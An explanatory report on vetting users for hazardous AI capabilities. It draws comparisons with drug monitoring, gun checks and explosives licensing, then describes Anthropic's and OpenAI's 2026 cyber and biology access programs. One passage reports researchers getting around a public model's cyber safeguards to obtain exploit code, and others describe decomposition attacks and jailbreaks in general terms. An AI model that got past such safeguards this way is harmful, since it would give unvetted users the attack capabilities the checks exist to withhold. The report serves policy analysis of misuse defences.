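# Can vetting users keep dangerous AI capabilities from misuse? Evidence from prescription monitoring, gun checks and explosives licensing

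## What vetting is, and why AI is compared with drugs, guns and explosives

Vetted access means giving a capability only to users whose identity, affiliation or purpose the supplier has checked. AI companies now apply it to their models' most hazardous capabilities, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology. The general public gets a restricted service, and professionals who pass a check get more. Other fields used vetting long before AI. American states keep databases of who receives addictive drugs, licensed gun dealers run a background check before a sale, and anyone who wants commercial explosives needs a permit. Researchers have had years to study what these older schemes achieved, while the AI programs are too new to have much of a record.

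### Why a supplier asks who the user is

A capability is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, often through the same steps. In cybersecurity, a company's security team writes a short program that demonstrates a software flaw to confirm that the flaw is real and test whether the repair works. An intruder writes much the same program to break in. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the biological example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who hopes to alter a virus to evade existing immunity.

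Filtering by content does not solve this problem. AI companies run classifiers, smaller automated systems that flag requests or outputs in a restricted subject, and a classifier can detect that a question concerns virology but not who typed it. Users can explain why they are asking, but Wybitul's central point is that such context is easy to fabricate, since anyone can claim to work on vaccines. The company therefore has to treat everyone in the grey zone alike. Refusing them all turns away working scientists, while answering them all leaves the company open to a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a plainly harmful request into a series of mundane ones and assembles the answers. Wybitul proposes seeking evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity document, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate, and asking for stronger evidence as the subject gets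 riskier. The proposal is conceptual, and Wybitul did not test it on real users.

Like AI providers, pharmacists, gun dealers and chemical suppliers can't tell from an order alone what the customer intends. An order for a pistol looks the same whether the customer plans target practice or a robbery. This is the main reason for comparing AI with drugs, guns and explosives.

### Four functions, three schemes

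Any vetting scheme has four functions: establishing identity, checking eligibility, recording use and revoking access. The older schemes put far more effort into some of these than others.

A prescription drug monitoring program, or PDMP, is a state database of dispensed controlled drugs that prescribers and pharmacists can consult. It is best at recording. Pharmacists enter each controlled drug they dispense, though the data reach the state at intervals ranging from monthly to under five minutes, according to CDC's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)*. The database does little to establish identity, since it relies on the patient details that pharmacies submit. The prescriber decides whether a patient is eligible. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) explains that a doctor may go ahead if the history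 shows a single prescriber and may refuse if it shows several, or an unusually large quantity. For a long time most doctors did not check the database. In Florida, fewer than one in ten created a login in the first year of a voluntary program. States responded with must-access mandates, which require prescribers to consult the PDMP before prescribing certain drugs. When New York introduced one in 2013, daily queries rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000. Ten states had such a mandate by the end of that year, but only five of them required a check regardless of the doctor's view of the patient. Three required it only on suspicion, Louisiana's applied only to pain clinics and Oklahoma's only to methadone. A PDMP has no real equivalent to revoking access. The closest is the power of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, to restrict a suspected misuser to one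 prescriber or one pharmacy.

A US firearm background check almost entirely tests eligibility. The customer attests on a federal form to being the actual buyer and not a prohibited person, and the dealer examines a government-issued identity document. The dealer then sends the customer's details to the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), run by the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and other records for anything that would bar the sale. Federal law bars felons, fugitives, people under certain domestic-violence orders and several other classes. *Firearms*, a guide for Congress (Cohen and Long, 2025), lists the possible answers: "proceed", "denied" or "delayed". If three business days pass after a delay with no final answer, the dealer may sell anyway. Rules that the Department of Justice drafted under a 2022 law extend the wait to up to 10 business days for some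 buyers under 21. Congress does not want a national gun registry, so the central record is deliberately limited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*, the FBI must destroy an approved buyer's record within 24 hours, while the dealer keeps the form so that investigators can trace a gun from a crime scene to its first retail buyer. Revocation is also weak. The check covers one sale, not the years of ownership that follow, and if the FBI learns too late that a buyer was ineligible, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) must retrieve the gun. Federal law requires no check for private gun transfers between residents of the same state.

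Explosives licensing performs all four functions more thoroughly than the other two schemes. Before 2003, Americans could buy explosives in their home state without a federal permit. The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 ended that. Under the new rules, described in an ATF newsletter (2003), managers responsible for explosives submit fingerprints and photographs. Employees who will handle the material, including truck drivers and the supervisor who holds the keys to the store, submit identifying details, and ATF checks each of them and issues letters of clearance. Gun shops have nothing comparable. *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks* (Parsons, 2026) reports that dealers gained the option of running NICS checks on their own staff only on November 27, 2026. Explosives permits also form access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and allowed uses. A limited permit lasts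 one year and allows six in-state deliveries, while a full user permit lasts three years and covers interstate purchases. ATF generally inspects holders at least once every three years. Federal regulations make it an offence to falsify the required records or to leave a theft unreported for more than 24 hours (eCFR). ATF can revoke a permit, but it must first give the holder a chance to comply unless the case is wilful or the public interest requires otherwise.

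Europe applies licensing earlier, to precursors, the chemicals from which a person could make explosives at home. Under the European Union (2019) regulation, authorities may license members of the public only for a few restricted chemicals with a legitimate private use, and only up to a set concentration. Each time a business buys a restricted chemical, the seller must ask for proof of identity, the buyer's trade and the intended use, and keep the answers for 18 months, according to a European Parliament summary. This is probably the closest of the older arrangements to AI vetting, because the seller must ask about purpose. Its weakness is that the seller can verify a company's registration number far more easily than what the company intends to do with the chemical.

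In the United States, a PDMP informs a prescriber's judgement, whereas a gun background check returns a decision. A doctor sees the patient's whole history with the patient in the room, and may judge it well, hastily or too cautiously. According to ATF's *Questions and Answers*, a dealer who receives a "denied" response does not learn the reason; the buyer has to write to the FBI or the state agency to find out, and can then contest the record. This difference matters when interpreting the evidence, because the effect of a PDMP depends on the habits of thousands of doctors, while the effect of a gun check depends on the quality of the records and whom the law bars. Someone with a clean record and bad intentions will pass a gun check. An AI company also has to choose whether staff weigh each application or an automated lookup decides. It has an advantage in recording use and revoking access,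 at least while the model stays on its own servers. It can log every request and close an account at once, whereas a pharmacist cannot take back tablets already dispensed.

### How vetting fails

Two kinds of error can happen at the check itself. In a false refusal, the supplier turns away a legitimate user or request, such as a gun buyer whose name and birth date resemble a felon's. A missed misuser is a malicious user who passes. The 2007 Virginia Tech shooter bought guns from a licensed dealer after NICS cleared him. According to Cohen and Long, it cleared him because the mental-health rulings that should have barred him had never reached the system. Stricter rules usually reduce missed misusers but increase false refusals, while better records can reduce both.

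Other failures happen after the check or bypass it. In diversion, an approved holder passes a controlled item to someone who was not approved. A patient who sells leftover tablets is diverting them, and so is a straw purchaser, who passes the background check and buys a gun for someone who could not pass it. An AI customer who shares a vetted account with an unapproved person would also be diverting access.

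Displacement occurs when acquisition or misuse moves from a controlled channel to an uncontrolled one. A barred gun buyer may find a private seller. A patient may cross a state line, which made sense in the period that Buchmueller and Carey studied because state databases had little or no connection. Substitution occurs when a blocked user switches to a different product that serves the same purpose, such as heroin in place of prescription opioids. In AI, the substitute could be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The two can overlap, since heroin is both a different product and an illegal purchase, but they call for different remedies. A government can address displacement by extending the check to the other channel, with shared databases or checks on private gun sales. Extending the check doesn't prevent substitution unless someone can also control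 the other product.

### How researchers measure the effect

The number of people a vetting scheme turns away is a poor measure of how much harm it prevents. The FBI ran 128.6 million gun checks from late 1998 through 2018 and denied about 1.6 million of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of the people denied would never have hurt anyone, and some surely got a gun elsewhere. To work out how much violence the checks prevented, one has to estimate what would have happened without them.

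The usual tool is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopt a policy with the change in places that do not. Suppose that State A adopts a must-access mandate and State B, with the same population, does not. These are invented overdose deaths per 100,000 people:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (adopts) | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| State B (does not) | 12 | 20 | +8 |

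Deaths per 100,000 rose by 6 in State A, which had a mandate, but that doesn't show the mandate failed, because they rose by 8 in the state without one. If State A would have had the same increase without the mandate, it would have reached 28, so the mandate's estimated effect is 2 fewer deaths per 100,000.

The conclusion depends on that "if", which statisticians call the parallel trends assumption. Stone, Schuler and colleagues (2025), in *Choosing an analytic approach*, stress that nobody can test it directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in State A without its mandate. Researchers can check whether the two states moved together before the mandate, but this can only suggest that the assumption holds.

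The assumption is least reliable when states legislate in a crisis. States with high overdose rates may be more likely to pass laws against overdoses, in which case adopters differ from non-adopters in the outcome being studied. The same table is consistent with opposite effects of State A's mandate. If State A acted because its deaths were accelerating and would have risen by 10 per 100,000, the mandate prevented 4 deaths per 100,000 and the method finds only half the benefit. If its epidemic was close to its peak and deaths would have risen by only 4 per 100,000, the mandate added 2 deaths per 100,000.

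Governments also tend to pass several laws at once in a crisis. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* used a form of difference-in-differences to study a range of drug policies, and notes that it is difficult to separate their effects. The illegal drug supply also changes. By 2020, more than 90% of opioid deaths involved illicitly manufactured fentanyl, according to *Drug policies and annual opioid overdose mortality in U.S. states*. A shift that large, reaching different regions at different times, is easily mistaken for the effect of a law.

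Displacement can also distort the comparison. Suppose deaths would have risen by 7 per 100,000 in both states without the mandate, and the mandate only sends some of A's patients over the border, moving one death per 100,000 from A to B. Deaths then rise by 6 in A and 8 in B, as in the table above. The comparison suggests that the mandate prevented 2 deaths per 100,000, when it prevented none.

A subtler problem arises because states rarely adopt a policy in the same year. The classic version of the method uses early adopters as part of the comparison group for late ones. If the early adopters' mandates are still reducing deaths by a growing amount, the late adopters' mandates will look less effective than they are. Newer versions of the method drop these comparisons, but Stone and colleagues write that the issue received little attention until fairly recently, so older estimates deserve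 some caution.

The method also needs a place where the policy did not apply. The permit requirement in the Safe Explosives Act took effect nationwide on one day in May 2003, so there is no comparison group. Researchers can only project the earlier trend forward and look for a break in it, which is a weak test because bombings are rare. Evaluators would have the same problem if an AI company changed its access rules for every customer at once.

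## How AI companies vet users in 2026

Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, both run vetting programs for cybersecurity and for biology. The public gets a restricted model, and vetted users get a more permissive one. This arrangement has stayed much the same, but both companies rewrote their entry rules several times during 2026, and Anthropic's next change takes effect on December 15.

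### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Classifiers in Fable look for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The system passes those requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards in Mythos.

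Vetting determines how strictly Anthropic applies the classifiers to each customer. If an ordinary Fable customer asks for an exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system), they get whatever Opus 4.8 will provide, while an approved Mythos customer can get the stronger model's response.

Since June, Anthropic has loosened its limits on the public version of Fable, faster for cybersecurity than for biology. With Fable 5.1, it began to let the public version search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. In August, Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this left Fable unusable for professional biology and drug development.

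The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Most scientists therefore probably lose little by using Fable, the public version, though a virologist may lose nearly all of the model's value.

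### From fifty chosen partners to open applications

Vetted access to Mythos began on April 7, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The project initially gave roughly 50 selected organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before models of similar ability became generally available or reached attackers. The partners included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*.

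On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

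A gun background check lets a dealer sell to anyone the law does not bar, whereas Anthropic chose the organisations whose protection mattered most to everyone else. Choosing by hand can work for 200 well-known institutions. But Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and no company can pick that many by hand.

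Anthropic reached more users in two ways. The first avoids vetting most of them. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 21, 2026), Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt the model directly, and that the danger is much lower if they receive only a specific output. Its Claude Security product therefore began running Mythos 5 on customers' code and returning a list of flaws with suggested patches, without letting customers ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security vendors to build the model into their products on the same principle.

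The second route was to take applications. Anthropic already ran a Cyber Verification Program, which reduced safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for approved organisations. On October 6 it replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers and extended them to Mythos. Any customer on a paid plan can now apply, including individuals.

### The export-control episode

Between the June expansion and the October opening, the US government briefly imposed its own entry requirement. Shortly after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, as Turner recounts in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*. Presumably it could not sort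 its customers by citizenship that quickly.

The trouble had started when researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public model. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic pointed out that other models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new classifier to block this specific technique and reported that it does so in more than 99% of cases.

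The government then lifted the controls, and access to the two models returned in stages. A group of US organisations regained Mythos 5 after officials gave approval on June 26, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide on July 1. At that point Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access for the remaining US and foreign Glasswing partners. It was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious a safeguard bypass is, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

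Nationality is a crude criterion because it doesn't show what someone plans to do with a model. The order also cut off Glasswing partners that Anthropic had already vetted, because of a weakness in the version it sells to unvetted users. Both versions use the same underlying model, so a flaw in Fable's classifiers can give unvetted users some of the capabilities that vetting is meant to restrict.

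### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for applicants, describes the three tiers that replaced the single level of access. All three cover the same recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but they differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards. Safeguards in other subjects, such as biology, stay in place in every tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
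|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Allowed work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorised attacks on systems to test them; writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
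| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Defense Access mostly checks applicants' identity. An individual needs an original government-issued photo document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work, and organisations attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key works like a password that gives a customer's software access to the model, so replacing it often limits how long a stolen key stays useful. From December 15, Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

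Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission in order to find weaknesses, and here Anthropic wants evidence of a track record. An established testing firm can qualify to apply with a single credential in its own name, such as full membership in an international forum of incident-response teams, a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these must show four things:

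- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive-security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A company's in-house team must document the company's security program, name its leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves every test in advance. It must also provide staff certifications, public research or a redacted test report. Government teams must meet similar requirements but don't have to provide proof of a wider security program.

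Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, for instance in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This partly answers Wybitul's objection that anyone can invent a reason for asking, because a year-old company registration or an accreditation is much harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. But Anthropic can't use evidence of what an applicant does for a living to predict how a particular employee will behave.

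Security controls also tighten. Red Team applicants attest that they use phishing-resistant logins, company-domain accounts, devices the organisation controls and restrictions on outbound network traffic, and that they run background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic can enforce some of these requirements through its own software, which keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply. For the background checks, it relies on the customer's word. Explosives licensing is stricter here because ATF runs the checks itself.

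Specialized Access is meant for a very small group. The guide's examples of target systems are flight operating systems, power grids and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth "in collaboration with the US government". The guide does not specify which agency takes part or whether officials can veto an applicant.

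Every tier still bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Two further rules are meant to prevent diversion. Organisations in the upper two tiers may add only members of the team named in the application, and if they exceed the user limit, all their workspaces lose special access until they are back under it. Approval also covers only work on the customer's own systems and independent bug hunting within the rules of the relevant program. A firm using the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, and its clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let clients do either.

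Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse and people can review what its automated monitors flag. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Customers who are already exempt from retention can stay exempt for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would run automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own cloud, which would let more customers avoid handing over their data. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review, so only exempt organisations can use the program there.

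Reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because demand is high. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that access while they wait, and those turned down may apply again after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies, which gives it more freedom than ATF has to revoke an explosives permit.

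### Anthropic's biology program

The biology program came later and is less open. In June, only selected researchers got access to Mythos 5 for biology (HLTH, 2026). On August 27, Anthropic wrote that it was setting up an access program for life-science professionals with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Everyone else in biology and chemistry could use only Opus-class models, including the academic scientists to whom Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions that day. A verified principal investigator could get a subscription for the whole lab, but verification did not give the lab access to the restricted biology capabilities.

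Anthropic has named the scheme the Life Sciences Verification Program and invites researchers to apply through it for advanced capabilities. The company's page for Mythos 5.2 has no tiers, document lists or review times for biologists like those in the cyber guide.

### OpenAI's route from identity checks to Daybreak

Unlike Anthropic, which had started with institutions, OpenAI started by vetting individuals. On February 5, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in which security professionals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals. GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's most capable model for cybersecurity at the time, prompted the pilot, which OpenAI justified by citing the dual-use problem. Teams that needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program.

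A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its own program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic had chosen who could take part, but OpenAI thought it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, chiefly identity verification, and planned to automate the process over time. But it also added higher tiers for people willing to undergo further checks, and gave the highest tier access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a new model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI initially limited this model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

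By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the responses at each level to requests involving a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 declined to write a working demonstration of the exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three, built the tool for attacking the live target and tested it successfully on a local server.

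Even verified users could not get help with stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. But a model cannot verify with certainty that a live website belongs to the person asking. At the top level of access, OpenAI relied on stronger verification, account controls and monitoring to make up for that.

On August 10 OpenAI reorganised the program under the name Daybreak. The change came after many defenders had found that the leading models often refused their requests, and days after OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because of the hacking ability it showed in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models without the outer screening system. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

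OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, and published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

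Removing the outer screen made almost no difference on these requests because OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse them, so it had to train a different model for Red users. The test measured compliance more than skill. On another OpenAI test, which asked for vulnerability reports, GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than the general model. The main advantage of Red over Blue is permission to make such requests, and OpenAI recommends Blue for most defensive work.

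Both Daybreak tiers accept individuals as well as organisations, so a lone researcher can apply to use OpenAI's most permissive cyber models. Anthropic limits the equivalent work to organisations. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, restricts them to approved uses, monitors their accounts and requires legal attestations. Since September 1 it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that a thief cannot copy through phishing.

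On the application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks for additional identification and a professional use case, and asks whether the applicant works for or on behalf of a government. It states on the form that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that it relies on them in combination with its other cyber safeguards.

### OpenAI's two biology programs

For biology, OpenAI offers both its ordinary models and GPT-Rosalind, a family of models specialised for life-science research. It launched GPT-Rosalind on April 16 for qualified business customers in the United States. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), a customer must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI opened the program to eligible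 organisations worldwide on September 11.

OpenAI has since split Rosalind into two tiers, according to its help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research covers what OpenAI calls frontier biological work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery users get the older model but stricter monitoring, even though more dangerous material is usually monitored more closely. This suggests that OpenAI is relying on its stronger initial review of Research customers to compensate for the lighter monitoring.

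An authorised member of the organisation applies for access to Rosalind and describes the intended research. A verified owner or administrator then accepts the terms and activates the access, and approved users need the right permissions inside the organisation's account. Laboratories at American universities without an institution-wide agreement can apply separately through their principal investigator or another designated lead. One laboratory's approval does not cover others just because they use the same university's email addresses. Customers may use Rosalind only for internal work, and may not resell access or build it into a product for outsiders.

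OpenAI has a separate scheme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, for organisations that need ordinary GPT models with fewer obstacles in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation, have authority to apply for their institution and have a research purpose that fits its mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

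The contract makes the customer do much of the policing. The terms provide for channels through which staff can report misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate and a named person responsible for insider threats. The customer must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, the same time limit that US regulations set for reporting stolen explosives. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. If someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party suffers damage, the customer generally has to cover OpenAI's liability. An institution that signs therefore has a financial reason to watch its own staff, an incentive that pharmacy patients and gun buyers do not have in quite the same form.

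### No published record of decisions

Neither company has published how many people or organisations have applied to these programs, or how many it approved, refused or later removed. The nearest figures are Glasswing's two cohorts of roughly 50 and 150 partners, and OpenAI's statement in April that it was scaling up to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic has not said how many laboratories are among its "first participants" in biology.

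Anthropic has reported that by early June, the original Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws. This is evidence of a substantial benefit to defenders, but Anthropic selected these organisations by hand, so their results don't show how well the October application process separates honest applicants from dishonest ones. The FBI's gun-check data has limits, but the FBI at least publishes how many buyers it checked and how many it denied.

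## The case for vetting users

No published record shows whom the companies approved or refused, so the case for vetting rests mainly on argument and on the practice of other industries. Supporters share the premise that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, as OpenAI stated when it expanded its cyber program in April.

### What better filters can't fix

Wybitul argues most explicitly that even with better methods of judging content, a company would still treat honest experts and attackers alike in the grey zone. Developers can train a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), but users don't need a jailbreak to get answers to questions in the grey zone. Developers can try to delete the dangerous knowledge from the model, but then vaccine designers lose access to it too. They can also train the model to consider the user's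 circumstances, but its only information about those circumstances is what the user types.

Wybitul therefore proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and letting users unlock subjects one at a time. The provider and outside specialists sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what evidence each one requires. In an example from pathogen biology, users need no check for basic knowledge, proof of identity for protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and a biosafety certificate for information on viral surface proteins. The system classifies each answer as the model produces it, looks up the user's credentials and stops the answer if the user lacks the required one. It then tells the user which check would unlock the answer. In borderline cases, the system can keep fuller logs and review the answer before releasing it. Decomposition attacks become harder because the innocent-looking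 pieces also require credentials.

The classifier is probably the weakest part. Ordinary classifiers are practical today, but they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the gap. A separate model for each level of permission would be hardest to trick, since the public version would lack the restricted knowledge, but a provider might have to maintain dozens. Wybitul also suggests storing each restricted subject in its own module within one model. An attacker who kept a module switched off to avoid detection would also lose its knowledge, but this design is untested.

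Wybitul puts the one-time cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. The cited service lists prices starting at $2, and the figure doesn't cover staff who assess a laboratory or a research plan. To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul imagines a crude system that demands verification for every query about pathogens. In a dataset of one million Claude conversations, 0.85% fell under topics that matched a list of biology keywords. By comparison, one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries. But the conversations came from Claude's free and Pro plans, which may not represent professional laboratories. Even if few queries overall are about pathogens, most of a virologist's queries may be.

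Wybitul concedes several limits. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that honest researchers need. Some certificates don't exist in every country, so providers would need a manual route for scientists who can't get them. Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates a record that could leak or be used for surveillance.

### A head start for defenders

In cybersecurity, many supporters of vetting want to equip defenders as much as they want to stop attackers. Their strategy, which they call differential access, is to shape who gets advanced cyber capabilities, and when, so that defenders gain an advantage. They object that developers usually ask how someone could misuse a capability but seldom which defenders could use it safely. A restriction that keeps a tool from defenders leaves them worse off if hostile states build or steal something similar.

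Under differential access, a developer promotes low-risk tools widely, offers riskier ones to vetted defenders and keeps the most dangerous for very few. It chooses defenders by how securely they can handle the tool and how many other people depend on them. The maker of a major operating system ranks high on both. A town depends on its small water utility, but the utility may have nobody who can keep a powerful model secure, so it might do better to get the benefits through a security vendor.

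The process has four steps:

- **Application.** The defender describes itself and, for higher levels of access, the intended use and the staff involved.
- **Authorisation.** The developer checks the organisation's legal status and security practices, and may run background checks on staff. An independent body could do this instead, which would help when the applicant competes with the developer. Approval can expire when the project ends.
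- **Authentication.** Approved users prove who they are at each login, for instance with a hardware key. The riskiest capabilities might be available only on terminals inside a controlled building.
- **Monitoring.** The developer looks for signs of a stolen account or a change of purpose.

Monitoring is the hardest step to agree on. Login times and request volumes reveal little confidential information. Prompts and answers are better evidence of misuse, but they may also reveal a client's unfixed security flaws. Customers may prefer whichever developer monitors them least. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit use of its more permissive models where it could see less of how they were used, such as when it retained no data or when requests arrived through another company's platform.

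OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which to strengthen defences before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. If such a window exists, vetting only has to keep a capability from attackers long enough for defenders to find and repair the worst flaws. The argument seems stronger for software than for biology, because a company can often patch a known flaw quickly, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

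### Matching the check to the biological tool

The most detailed proposal for biology comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) covers specialised tools trained on biological data, such as programs that design proteins. Under the framework, the check depends on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user receives. A user may download the full model, including its code, training data and weights (the numerical parameters learned in training), or send requests to a copy the developer hosts.

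| Risk level | Example | Who may download it | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not validated by experiment | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
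| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

To count as identified and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. Users who must also show a reason might take a video call or present a government identity document, and point to publications or other evidence that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would check grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, and might contact one of the user's colleagues who knows the plans. When an order resembles a dangerous pathogen, companies that synthesise DNA often go further and ask for approval signed by the institution's biosafety officer.

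Hosted access needs a lighter check than downloading because the developer can still monitor use and refuse requests. A person who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass on copies that nobody can recall. Carter and Butchello therefore see managed access as the foundation for other kinds of oversight. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, calls access control the most consequential layer of defence because it determines whether a developer can enforce later safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, extend the argument to all frontier systems. They accept that tiers will not eliminate misuse, but value the ability to monitor, revoke and trace access. They also propose that regulators or independent institutes assign the tiers, so that developers don't decide alone.

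Vetted users need not get access to everything. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology requests models refuse, recommends dividing the refused material into two parts. Models would withhold one part from almost everyone and give verified scientists access to the other under institutional oversight, with continued restrictions on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. *BioTIER* lists shared credentials, spoofing and the difficulty of verifying intent as unsolved problems.

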